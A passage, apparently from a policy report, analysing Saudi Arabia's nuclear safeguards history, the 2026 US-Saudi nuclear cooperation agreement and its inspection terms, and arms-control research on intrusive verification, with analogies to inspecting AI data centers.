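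The clearest solution, which the Carnegie Endowment described in 2018, was for Saudi Arabia to rescind the protocol and negotiate subsidiary arrangements, the detailed rules for applying an agreement at each facility. That would put Saudi Arabia on the same terms as other countries with power reactors. Carnegie also linked routine inspections to the interests of the governments whose companies hoped to build the Saudi plants.

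Construction ran years behind schedule. In late 2023 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that the reactor was almost complete and that INVAP had finished the fuel and was going to ship it. He also said full safeguards would have to be in place "from the moment Saudi has a research reactor", according to Zawya's *IAEA chief says Saudi research reactor almost complete*.

### How the exemption ended

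The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, had already announced the change on September 25, 2023, when he told the IAEA's annual conference that his government had "decided recently to rescind the Small Quantities Protocol". World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia reiterates plans for nuclear energy* (2023) quotes him as saying that officials were setting up the mechanisms for full safeguards with the IAEA's help.

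He gave no date. A Reuters story carried by VOA, *Saudi Arabia plans to allow tougher nuclear oversight by IAEA this year* (2024), reported no immediate signs of follow-through. The IAEA received the formal request in July 2024, ten months after the announcement. At the agency's next annual conference, Saudi Arabia said that it and the IAEA were completing subsidiary arrangements so that the rescission could take effect by the end of December (Kingdom of Saudi Arabia, 2024).

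On August 7, 2024, Saudi Arabia, which had been a member of the IAEA since 1962, also accepted the agreement that gives the agency's staff legal privileges and immunities. The 2009 safeguards agreement already promised inspectors the same immunities, in a part that the exemption had never suspended, so the move changed less for them than it seemed to. Grossi welcomed the protection for his staff, and *Saudi Arabia Increases Its Cooperation with World's Nuclear Watchdog* (Henderson, 2024) presented the move as a notable advance in Saudi willingness to accept oversight.

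The rescission took effect through an exchange of letters on December 31, 2024, the date given in the IAEA's circular, *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2024). The suspended provisions, including those on inspections, then began to apply. UNIDIR places the rescission in November. The Arms Control Association writes that Saudi Arabia negotiated its comprehensive safeguards agreement in 2024, but the agreement had been in force since 2009.

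#### What has happened since

In September 2025 Prince Abdulaziz said that Saudi Arabia had fully implemented the agreement as of early that year, the Saudi Gazette (2025) reported. If the standard deadline ran from the rescission, the initial report on all nuclear material in the country was due by January 30, 2025. The IAEA may not publish the details of such reports, and neither side appears to have announced that Saudi Arabia submitted this one. There is also no public account of the first inspections. The minister's statement suggests that the subsidiary arrangements are complete, but he did not say so directly.

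The IAEA's findings for 2024 add little to this record. Saudi Arabia gave up the 1974 protocol on the last day of the year, so it appears to have received a finding that covers only declared material, as is usual for a state without an Additional Protocol. That finding can hardly reflect routine inspections, because the full agreement was in operation for only one day.

The reactor still had no fuel in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspectors may therefore have had few places to visit, so an uneventful first year would be weak evidence of how Saudi officials respond to inconvenient requests from inspectors.

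### Why Saudi Arabia refuses the Additional Protocol

Ending the exemption did not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, which it has declined for more than two decades. Saudi officials have said little in public about their reasons, so most explanations come from foreign analysts.

#### Sovereignty and sensitive sites

Sovereignty is the reason analysts attribute most directly to the Saudi government. According to Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, officials believe the Additional Protocol would let the IAEA inspect anywhere in the country, and worry about visits to sensitive government or cultural sites. However, according to the article, inspectors need solid information about suspicious nuclear activity before they can visit such a place.

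Both positions have some basis in the protocol, which lets the IAEA name any location for sampling but also provides for managed access. A government worried only about palaces or religious sites could have asked the IAEA how managed access would work there. There is no public record that Riyadh asked before refusing.

This objection applies more readily to AI than an objection to counting uranium would, because a data center's owner could also complain that inspectors would see things unrelated to their inspection.

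#### Equal treatment and parity with Iran

In 2005 Saudi Arabia said it would do more only if every other state with a Small Quantities Protocol did so too. This is the best-documented Saudi argument for equal treatment, and it concerned that protocol, not the Additional Protocol.

A narrower version would be that Saudi Arabia should not accept more inspection than Iran, its main regional rival. Saudi officials do not appear to have given this reason in public. Iran also applied its Additional Protocol for five years, until 2021, and Saudi Arabia did not follow, which counts against this explanation. Parity with Iran may matter more to Saudi demands about enrichment, which Iran has and Saudi Arabia lacks.

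#### Bargaining value

The United States wanted Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, which gave Riyadh a reason to hold it back as a concession to trade in talks on a nuclear cooperation agreement. The two governments sought that agreement under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that they had made no significant progress because of "persistent differences" over nonproliferation conditions, including the Additional Protocol and limits on enrichment and reprocessing.

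The Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* similarly interprets the 2023 announcement about the Small Quantities Protocol as a concession in negotiations over normal relations with Israel, in which Saudi Arabia was also seeking American nuclear technology. On that account, Riyadh gave up the protocol's exemption and kept acceptance of the Additional Protocol as a concession it could offer later.

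Washington eventually dropped its demand, which is consistent with Saudi leaders having been bargaining, but also with their having objected on principle throughout. A trade would have been clearer evidence of bargaining, but none took place.

#### Uranium and the fuel cycle

The Additional Protocol would also expose Saudi Arabia's plans to more scrutiny than the UAE's. Saudi Arabia has explored for uranium with a Chinese state company and wants to make nuclear fuel for its own use and for export. In a 2022 report, the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, judged Saudi deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. Henderson writes that the IAEA was particularly concerned about this work because, without a commercial case, it was unclear why anyone was pursuing it.

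Saudi Arabia publicly bases its position on treaty rights. At an NPT meeting in the spring of 2025, its delegate said that the treaty guarantees peaceful nuclear energy, including the use of national natural resources, according to the Saudi Gazette. This argument supports a right to mine and process uranium, but it does not justify keeping inspectors away from the mines.

#### The statements about an Iranian bomb

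Two statements by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's de facto ruler, suggest a more troubling possible explanation. In March 2018 he told CBS News that Saudi Arabia did not want a nuclear bomb, but that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible", according to the Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia Threatens to Seek Nuclear Weapons*. He repeated the threat in an interview in September 2023, less than a week before his energy minister announced the end of the exemption.

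Adel al-Jubeir, then foreign minister, repeated the point in June 2018. Prince Faisal bin Farhan, foreign minister in 2022, said that year that "all bets are off" if Iran obtained an operational nuclear weapon. If Saudi Arabia built a weapon, it would violate the NPT, and the effort would usually begin with the kind of undeclared work that the Additional Protocol helps inspectors find. A government that wanted to keep this option open would have a strong reason to refuse the protocol.

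However, the statements are public and conditional, and they also serve to warn Iran and to remind Washington what might follow if it does not protect Saudi Arabia. Barbara Slavin of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, points out that states have rarely built a bomb just because a rival did, and that restraint and hedging have been far more common.

The US government's assessment, sent to Congress in August 2026, calls the crown prince's remarks "concerning" and then cites Saudi Arabia's repeated commitments to the NPT. *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington institute that opposes the agreement, says this downplays the problem. The Arms Control Association adds that the assessment does not adequately explain why Saudi Arabia refuses the Additional Protocol. Without that explanation, outsiders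 cannot tell whether it refuses because it wants to hide something or because it dislikes foreign inspectors.

This motive has no close counterpart in AI. If fear of Iran explains much of the Saudi refusal, the refusal is a poor guide to how the kingdom would treat data center inspections, unless its leaders came to see their computing power as a similar deterrent. The motives of sovereignty and bargaining are more likely to apply to AI inspections too.

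### Two readings of the 2024 decision

The end of the exemption may mean that Riyadh had become more willing to be inspected, or that it accepted a legal duty shortly before that duty became unavoidable.

| | If Riyadh had become more willing | If Riyadh was meeting a legal duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The exemption ends well before fuel is due | The exemption ends as fuel is about to arrive | It ended about a year after INVAP finished the fuel, but the reactor was still empty in September 2026 |
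| Preparation | Legal steps begin early and proceed without delay | Legal steps wait until the reactor is nearly finished | The government announced its decision in 2023 and made the formal request ten months later |
| Further access | Saudi Arabia accepts some inspections that no rule requires | Saudi Arabia accepts the full agreement and stops there | It had not accepted the Additional Protocol by November 2026 |

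The timing is the hardest fact to interpret. Saudi Arabia could legally have kept inspectors out by leaving the protocol alone until fuel entered the reactor, but it gave up the exemption at least twenty months earlier. The UAE's exemption stopped operating in February 2017, three years before its regulator licensed the country's first reactor. By this measure the two countries behaved more alike than their reputations suggest.

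But Saudi officials probably did not expect the reactor to stay empty for so long. Grossi had described the fuel as ready to ship, and in August 2024 Henderson wrote that the reactor was close to coming online. If the government expected to load fuel in 2025, it was giving up only a few months of exemption. It would also have had to notify the IAEA six months before the fuel arrived.

Saudi Arabia's decision to rescind the protocol instead of adopting the 2005 version does not show generosity either, because the revised version would have been useless to a country that had nearly finished a reactor.

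Saudi Arabia invited IAEA reviews of its nuclear infrastructure in 2018 and its regulator in 2023, which is some evidence of greater willingness to accept inspections. But it needed both to work before it could run a power plant, and a government can choose when to invite advisers and what to show them, so these reviews are weaker evidence than granting a right of inspection would be.

Commercial plans explain the decision better than a general change of attitude. UNIDIR attributes it to Saudi Arabia's plans for nuclear power to play a larger role in its energy supply. The country needed foreign companies to build the reactors, and it particularly wanted American technology. Both Saudi Arabia and the UAE accepted inspections that were a condition of buying what they wanted, but only the UAE went well beyond the minimum.

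Ahmad (2024), a researcher at King Saud University in Riyadh, thought Saudi Arabia would probably follow its neighbors eventually and conclude an Additional Protocol. It had not done so by November 18, 2026, when IAEA chief Grossi nevertheless called the inspection terms in the planned US agreement "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026). By then Saudi Arabia was prepared to accept some access beyond its basic safeguards agreement, but only as part of a deal for American reactors and possibly enrichment.

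## The 2026 US-Saudi nuclear agreement

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement that does not require the Additional Protocol. Instead, Saudi Arabia accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement, which gives IAEA inspectors extra rights only at sites where the two countries work together. Neither agreement had taken effect by early December 2026.

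After more than a decade of talks, the Trump administration dropped the two conditions that had stalled them, the protocol and a ban on enrichment and reprocessing. In November 2025 it told Congress that it would settle for a bilateral arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association. Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, had written a bill with Senator Edward Markey when he was a senator to require both conditions in any Saudi deal, but it did not pass.

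Energy Secretary Chris Wright and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz, signed the two agreements. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents them as the legal foundation of a "multi-billion-dollar partnership". The plan is to build Westinghouse AP1000 power reactors at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026).

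On August 24 the administration sent both texts to Congress, which published them as House Document 119-191. Two side letters on carrying out the agreement remain classified and may change the effect of some public terms.

### What the bilateral safeguards agreement covers

Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards agreement still applies to all nuclear material in the country. The bilateral agreement adds duties at "covered sites". Saudi Arabia must use these sites for any enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication or related research it undertakes under the cooperation agreement. The same applies to conversion, which turns uranium concentrate into a form suitable for enrichment. The clause does not mention power reactors, but they are routinely inspected anyway because they hold nuclear material.

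The extra measures don't cover work outside the cooperation agreement. Saudi Arabia has sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. If one of those countries helped it make fuel, or if Saudi engineers did the work alone, inspectors would have only their ordinary rights. Nour Eid's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), written for the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, notes the same gap for future Saudi facilities in general.

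Saudi Arabia must send the IAEA the following information within 180 days and update it every year:

- a list of covered sites, with the "use, contents and activities" of each building where joint work takes place
- fuel-cycle research at covered sites that involves nuclear material
- the scale of any manufacturing of nuclear equipment connected with the cooperation agreement
- nuclear imports from the United States and their location, and exports of material that the agreement covers
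- a ten-year plan for nuclear fuel-cycle activities

Much of this list follows the Additional Protocol, under which the UAE also had to declare its plans for the next ten years. But the protocol requires descriptions of the buildings at every nuclear site in a country, whoever supplied the technology.

#### Notice and access

Inspectors may visit a covered site to check that the Saudi information is correct and complete, or to resolve a question about it. They must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, as is normal under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA decides how often to visit, but must keep visits to the minimum the agreement's purpose requires. Inspectors may also take environmental samples at the places they visit.

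On a covered site, then, an inspector in Saudi Arabia would have much the same powers as one in the UAE.

#### Places that Saudi Arabia has not listed

If the IAEA visits a covered site and still cannot resolve its question, the United States and Saudi Arabia agree to "immediately consult" the agency on how to resolve it. The Arms Control Association concludes from this clause that Saudi Arabia would not have to open any other location to inspectors.

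If inspectors swiped a surface at a covered site and found traces of uranium enriched further than Saudi Arabia had declared, they could return the next day and sample the neighboring buildings. If the evidence then pointed to a workshop in another city, the bilateral agreement would entitle them only to a meeting about it. Under an Additional Protocol, the IAEA could ask to take samples at the workshop, and the government would have to let inspectors in or try to satisfy them by other means.

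The IAEA could still ask for a special inspection under the comprehensive agreement, but Saudi Arabia could refuse, as North Korea did in 1993.

| | Bilateral safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Where short-notice visits apply | Covered sites | All nuclear sites and other declared locations |
| Notice | 24 hours; two hours if already on the site | 24 hours; two hours or less if already on the site |
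| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | No access outside covered sites | Declared to the IAEA, with access on request |
| Uranium mines and mills | No access if Saudi Arabia runs them alone | Declared to the IAEA, with access on request |
| Environmental sampling | At covered sites | At any location the IAEA names, subject to managed access |
| Suspicion about an unlisted place | Consultation | Request for complementary access |

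In a November 2026 brief on the Senate vote, the Arms Control Association lists another omission, wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect samples across a region to look for signs of hidden work. This probably matters less than the other gaps, because even the model Additional Protocol does not let the IAEA seek access for this sampling until the Board of Governors has approved the method and its procedures.

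Without access to mines, inspectors may not know how much uranium ore a country has produced, and so cannot tell whether some of it has gone missing before it enters the accounts. The bilateral agreement may also leave the IAEA without information about earlier Saudi mining and milling, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Grossi's comparison with the Additional Protocol

IAEA chief Rafael Grossi has been more positive about the arrangement. At a press conference on September 7, he called the Additional Protocol the "ideal setup" but said that the preparatory talks had produced additional powers for his agency. He said the powers covering enrichment, conversion and reprocessing would be "very, very similar" to those in an Additional Protocol. He did not elaborate (Murphy 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*).

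The public terms support Grossi's limited comparison: the notice periods match, and inspectors can take samples. His statement is compatible with the critics' main objection, because he was talking about sensitive activities that Saudi Arabia would carry out openly. The Additional Protocol is also meant to find activities that a government has not declared, and the bilateral agreement does little to help with that. Grossi also has an institutional reason to welcome the arrangement, since his inspectors would gain rights that they do not have in Saudi Arabia now.

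Two governments cannot give the IAEA new duties on their own, so the agency's 35-nation Board must approve the arrangement before joint nuclear work can begin. On September 7, Grossi said that he would present an agreement between the IAEA and Saudi Arabia to the Board once the details were final. On November 30, the Arms Control Association still called the bilateral safeguards agreement "proposed". That suggests the Board had not yet approved it, although the word may refer only to the review in Congress.

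### The enrichment terms

The agreement sets up a procedure through which Saudi Arabia could gain permission to enrich uranium, but it does not itself grant that permission. The United States can stop the procedure by withholding its written consent.

A two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study begins when the cooperation agreement takes effect. Officials from both countries will examine whether enrichment makes commercial sense and which technologies might suit a Saudi plant, including some that American companies would first have to develop or demonstrate in the United States. They must also consider proliferation risks and whether the IAEA could apply safeguards effectively. If both governments then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium received under the agreement or produced with equipment supplied under it. The two governments would still have to work out the arrangements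 for a plant and obtain any domestic approval needed to transfer the technology.

#### The 5% and 20% limits

The agreement limits enrichment to 5%, which is enough for most power reactors. The two governments can raise the limit to as much as 20%, but only after a second joint study on high-assay low-enriched uranium, the fuel enriched to between 5% and 20% that some advanced reactors need. Both figures are in the text, and some analysts say that the agreement limits enrichment to 5% while others say that it allows 20%. FDD describes the upper limit as "just under 20 percent".

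Most of the work of enrichment comes at the start, so the difference between the two limits is larger than it looks. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. It takes about 193 units to make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, the usual level for weapons, from natural uranium if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. If the plant starts with enriched uranium and leaves waste at the natural level, it needs about 43 units from a 5% stock and fewer than 16 from a 20% stock.

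A country with uranium enriched to 5% has already done more than three-quarters of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. Raising the limit from 5% to 20% would cut the remaining work by almost two-thirds. The lower limit gives inspectors useful extra time to notice a diversion, but it doesn't make building a bomb impossible.

#### Who would control the technology

The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons. Its agreement with South Korea has a similar path to enrichment below 20%, also subject to joint approval, but that path covers technology South Korea would develop itself.

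Press reports describe a possible "black box" enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, which Americans would build and operate without letting Saudi staff see the centrifuges. The agreement's public text does not describe such a plant, but it prohibits the transfer of "restricted data", a category in US law that includes information on producing the material for bombs. Richard Nephew, a former US official who took part in nuclear negotiations with Iran, argues in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) that this ban amounts to a black-box requirement, since nobody could lawfully tell the Saudis how the enrichment process works.

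#### If the study comes out against enrichment

Under the published terms, Saudi Arabia would not have American consent after a negative study, so it could not enrich any uranium that the agreement covers. The Wall Street Journal, in a report that the Arms Control Association summarizes, describes a further term under which, after ten years, Saudi Arabia could build its own enrichment program or find another supplier.

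The ten-year term does not appear in the public text but may be in one of the classified letters. If it exists, the American veto would be closer to a delay. The bilateral safeguards agreement would presumably not cover a plant that Saudi Arabia built alone or with another supplier. The IAEA would still routinely inspect such a plant because it would hold nuclear material, but inspectors would have no right to visit a workshop that made the plant's centrifuges.

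It is also unclear whether the 5% limit would apply to a plant the Saudis built without American technology. Nephew writes that they accepted the limit "in any event", which would include a plant of their own. The Arms Control Association describes it as a limit on a plant that uses American technology, in which case it would not apply to the independent program that worries critics most.

### The critics' objections and the replies to them

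The most serious objection is that inspections could miss secret nuclear work. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) argues that the administration is supporting Saudi enrichment under inspections "far weaker than the global standard". The administration's assessment of the agreement mentions added confidence against "possible diversion", meaning the theft or misuse of material that inspectors already know about. Inspections designed to detect diversion missed Iraq's secret program before 1991.

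Administration officials reply that the extra safeguards and other special terms more than make up for the missing protocol, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Nephew also defends the agreement, noting that it requires American consent at many stages, from the enrichment study to the choice of sites. He thinks this effectively gives Washington a veto over Saudi nuclear projects. American engineers and officials would also be closely involved in the program for decades.

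That involvement would make a joint facility harder to misuse, but it would do much less to reveal a separate one. The critics have the stronger argument on undeclared sites, and Nephew himself lists the risk of Saudi cheating among the problems the text leaves open.

The two sides are more evenly matched on enrichment. FDD calls the agreement a "notable loosening" of decades of American practice. The Arms Control Association warns that information could leak even from a black-box plant, because the Saudi nuclear regulator might need technical details about the plant and Saudi Arabia would have to declare it to the IAEA. Saudi Arabia might also seize the plant if relations with Washington broke down. Attacks by Yemen's Houthis on Saudi infrastructure have raised worries about whether the kingdom could protect nuclear sites.

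Nephew replies that the published text is stricter than what was described in the press accounts he had criticized in July. The study must weigh the risk of proliferation as well as the economics. It also includes conversion, so in his view Saudi Arabia could not build up a large supply of feed material that a secret enrichment plant could use. He stresses this point because Iran's conversion work began the dispute that eventually took its nuclear program to the UN Security Council.

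Nephew's argument depends on American control over the whole Saudi program, but the public terms are looser than they first appear. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers" for its reactors, fuel and other fuel-cycle activities. These can include any company that both governments accept in writing, and reporting on one of the classified letters suggests that Riyadh could turn to foreign companies that offered better terms. If so, the United States would have less control than Nephew expects, though outsiders cannot settle the question without the letters.

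#### Precedent

*Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised*, published by APLN, a network of former officials and experts in the Asia-Pacific, calculates that 55 of the 65 states with nuclear facilities but no nuclear weapons have accepted the Additional Protocol. These states are a better comparison for Saudi Arabia than all states are. The kingdom is one of about ten that have not accepted it, along with Iran, Egypt and Syria.

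The United States had led the campaign for the Additional Protocol since the 1990s. In a 2020 message to the IAEA, Trump wrote that "all countries should adopt the Additional Protocol". The Arms Control Association argues that Iran will not accept the protocol and a halt to enrichment if Saudi Arabia faces weaker terms. The UAE can ask to reopen its own agreement.

The deal may also conflict with the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which are not legally binding. The rules allow members to export enrichment technology to a country without an Additional Protocol if, until it has one, the country is applying "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". The bilateral arrangement might fit that description if the IAEA Board approved it, but the exception is meant for countries that are going to adopt the protocol, and Saudi Arabia has not promised to do so. The administration's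 public assessment does not discuss this problem.

Nephew accepts that the precedent is a concern and argues that the agreement should be assessed the same way whichever country had signed it. Other supporters say that Russia or China would otherwise help Saudi Arabia with fewer conditions. Neither has supplied it with enrichment technology, and both belong to the suppliers' group. Russia also prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of the reactors it builds, so it has a commercial reason not to help its customers make their own fuel.

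#### Reject, approve or add conditions

Experts who share these concerns disagree about what Congress should do. The Arms Control Association wants the Senate to reject the agreement. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, favors approving it while reducing its risks (Brookings, *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks*, 2026). In a September letter, 24 nonproliferation experts asked Congress to oppose the agreement or attach conditions. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, urged legislators to ask whether the agreement's more unusual features serve American interests.

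Congress might achieve more for inspectors by attaching conditions to the agreement than by blocking it. If Congress blocked it, Saudi Arabia would keep its comprehensive safeguards agreement but have no further obligations to the IAEA. A law that allowed exports only if Saudi Arabia accepted the Additional Protocol would preserve its incentive to do so. Congress attached a similar condition to an earlier agreement with China, requiring certification that China was meeting nonproliferation terms before export licenses could be issued. However, Saudi Arabia might refuse the protocol again, as it did for more than a decade, and buy its reactors elsewhere.

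### The review in Congress and the Abraham Accords

The foreign affairs committees have the first 30 days of the 90-day review, and the full Congress has the other 60. Long adjournments do not count, so the period that began in late August runs into December. Trump could veto a resolution against the agreement, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

In September, House Democrats proposed a bill to strike down the agreement (ABC News, *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced their own resolution of disapproval on October 15. *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Krakoff, 2026) presented it as a way to force a debate before the agreement took effect. By then, opponents had already secured a Senate vote, which they expected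 before December 13 (Dunya News, *US senators expect vote after midterms on Trump's nuclear power pact*, 2026).

On December 1 the two senators told reporters that the vote would come late that week or early the next. Markey called the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race in the Middle East". The Express Tribune reported that their resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers, which Republicans control until January. Congress had held no public hearings on the agreement by the end of November. On December 3 AGSI expected it to take effect later in the month.

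The dispute will probably continue after that. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Merkley and Markey have promised to keep trying to stop or restrict the agreement once their party takes control. A new law would face the same veto threat, but the majority can also hold hearings, demand documents and use its budget power to make cooperation harder.

#### The White House's demand about Israel

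Trump has added a condition that is not in the agreement's text. On July 23, the day after announcing the agreement, he wrote that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which the UAE, Bahrain and other states recognized Israel. Trump delayed sending the agreement to Congress over the issue, according to Nephew, and then sent it unchanged. ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* reported that the administration still insisted on the condition when it sent the agreement.

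Saudi officials have avoided contradicting Trump in public. They have talked instead about the business that the agreement offers American companies.

The agreement can take effect without Saudi recognition of Israel, but the administration could still withhold the exports needed to carry it out. The bilateral safeguards agreement applies only where the two countries cooperate, so inspectors would have no covered sites to visit until joint work began.

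### What Riyadh traded and what it withheld

The terms help show which parts of the Additional Protocol Saudi Arabia objects to. It accepted visits at a day's notice, environmental sampling, descriptions of buildings and a ten-year plan. It did not agree to let inspectors choose to visit places it had not listed. This fits the explanation that Saudi leaders fear visits to sensitive sites.

That explanation fits uranium mines and mills less well, because Saudi Arabia could have opened them to the IAEA without exposing a palace or religious site. Their omission may mean that Riyadh wants to keep its independent fuel-cycle work private. It may also simply result from how the agreement was drafted, since the negotiators tied every extra duty to cooperation with the United States.

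The US administration gave up its demand for the protocol eight months before the signing, so Saudi negotiators had no reason to offer it. The agreement therefore shows the least that the United States would accept in 2026, and Saudi Arabia might have conceded more under pressure. But the long deadlock before 2025 suggests it would not have, since Saudi Arabia had preferred no agreement to one on the earlier American terms.

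In 2009 the UAE accepted inspections across its whole territory and gave up enrichment to buy reactors. Saudi Arabia waited and obtained the prospect of reactors and a possible route to enrichment in return for giving inspectors access to selected sites. Its leaders may well conclude that they benefited from waiting.

An AI data center filled with American chips would be much like a covered site, because Saudi Arabia would know in advance which building inspectors meant to visit and would depend on the United States for the technology inside. Saudi Arabia has now signed an agreement that allows short-notice visits under those conditions. It has not agreed to let inspectors search for undeclared data centers.

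## Research on why governments accept or refuse intrusive inspection

In many earlier negotiations, governments refused inspections for reasons like Saudi Arabia's. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without helping a rival attack or spy on it, and that often no level of access meets both conditions.

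### The trade-off between transparency and security

The two political scientists model a bargain between a state that could secretly build a weapon and a rival that wants to prevent it. The rival offers better terms in their other disputes in return for restraint, and withdraws them if it catches the state cheating. Such a deal has to meet a transparency requirement, meaning that the rival is likely enough to detect cheating. It also has to meet a security requirement, meaning that what the rival learns from monitoring doesn't help it so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal.

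The transparency requirement comes down to one inequality:

*d × [s + t × (1 − s)] × surplus ≥ d × s × gain − cost*

Here *s* is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and *t* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The surplus is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. The gain is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if caught. *d* slightly discounts these results because they arrive a round later.

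With invented values of 0.9 for *d*, 0.2 for *s*, 1 for the surplus, 3 for the gain and 0.1 for the cost of arming, the deal holds if the rival detects at least 36% of unfinished attempts. If the gain rises to 4, the rival must detect at least 61%. Satellites and spies may be able to detect 36% but not 61%, and then the state has to let inspectors in.

The security requirement limits how much access the host can allow. If visits frequent enough to catch 61% of attempts to cheat would also show the rival where to aim its missiles, no deal is possible. Without that danger, the two sides could always find an acceptable level of inspection, however tempting it was to cheat, because greater access would not harm the host.

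How much the two requirements conflict depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for bombs with a ban on making that material into weapons. The first covers work done in reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and few. Inspectors would need to see far more to verify the second, because weapons work is small in scale, could take place at many military bases and can pass for ordinary explosives testing. Limits on technology with both civilian and military uses, such as AI chips, raise the same difficulty.

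Inspections are also riskier for a government that keeps much of its business secret, or whose inspected sites are close to other secrets. The UAE's nuclear plant was an easy case because it was a civilian site built to a foreign design. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia both keep much of their business secret, so inspectors of any kind would threaten to expose more there than in a country with a free press.

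#### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programs for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his survival. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would also have revealed how his guards protected him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide.

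The Iraqi case shows that a government may keep inspectors out of palaces and security offices even when it has no secret weapons program. The Saudi refusal alone is therefore not proof of such a program.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in plain view, so no one needed inspectors to count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

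In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting Soviet and American inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, but it later concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. For one production plant, American officials devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

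The arms races in the cases Coe and Vaynman chose account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how important the cases are, but not how often the trade-off prevented a deal. In all of them, the inspectors would have served a rival or an uncertain ally, whereas the UAE and Saudi Arabia were negotiating with the United States, their main security partner. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that adversaries first need a reason to negotiate. The Gulf states had an obvious one, since they wanted nuclear technology.

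A neutral inspectorate such as the IAEA should ease the trade-off, because it can report whether a state is complying and keep everything else confidential. But after the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq, a host has grounds to doubt that it will. An agreement can also leave the most sensitive sites off the list of places to be inspected. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no routine monitoring of military bases. The 2026 US-Saudi agreement, which lists the sites it covers, follows a similar pattern.

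A broader comparison also finds that the strength of verification depends on politics as well as on how dangerous the weapons are. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how strong their verification is, using measures such as the depth of access and whether inspections are automatic. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons. The highest scores went to START I (59), New START (57) and the 1987 missile treaty (54), all between Washington and Moscow. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers some of the most dangerous weapons, scored 19.

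Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to symmetry, because each superpower could demand that the other accept the same terms it did. The scores come from a two-day research event and depend on weights the team chose, so the ranking is only suggestive. Still, foreign inspection of Gulf data centers would lack that symmetry unless American data centers were open to inspectors too.

### Whether treaties change behavior

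The UAE has kept to its nuclear agreements, but it might have behaved the same way without them. Political scientists have argued about whether treaties change what states do since the 1990s, when several studies found that states mostly comply with their treaties and that little enforcement is needed.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that governments usually comply with treaties but disputed that this shows strong cooperation. They argued that governments comply largely because they write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties, they argued, give states more incentive to cheat and so need stronger enforcement.

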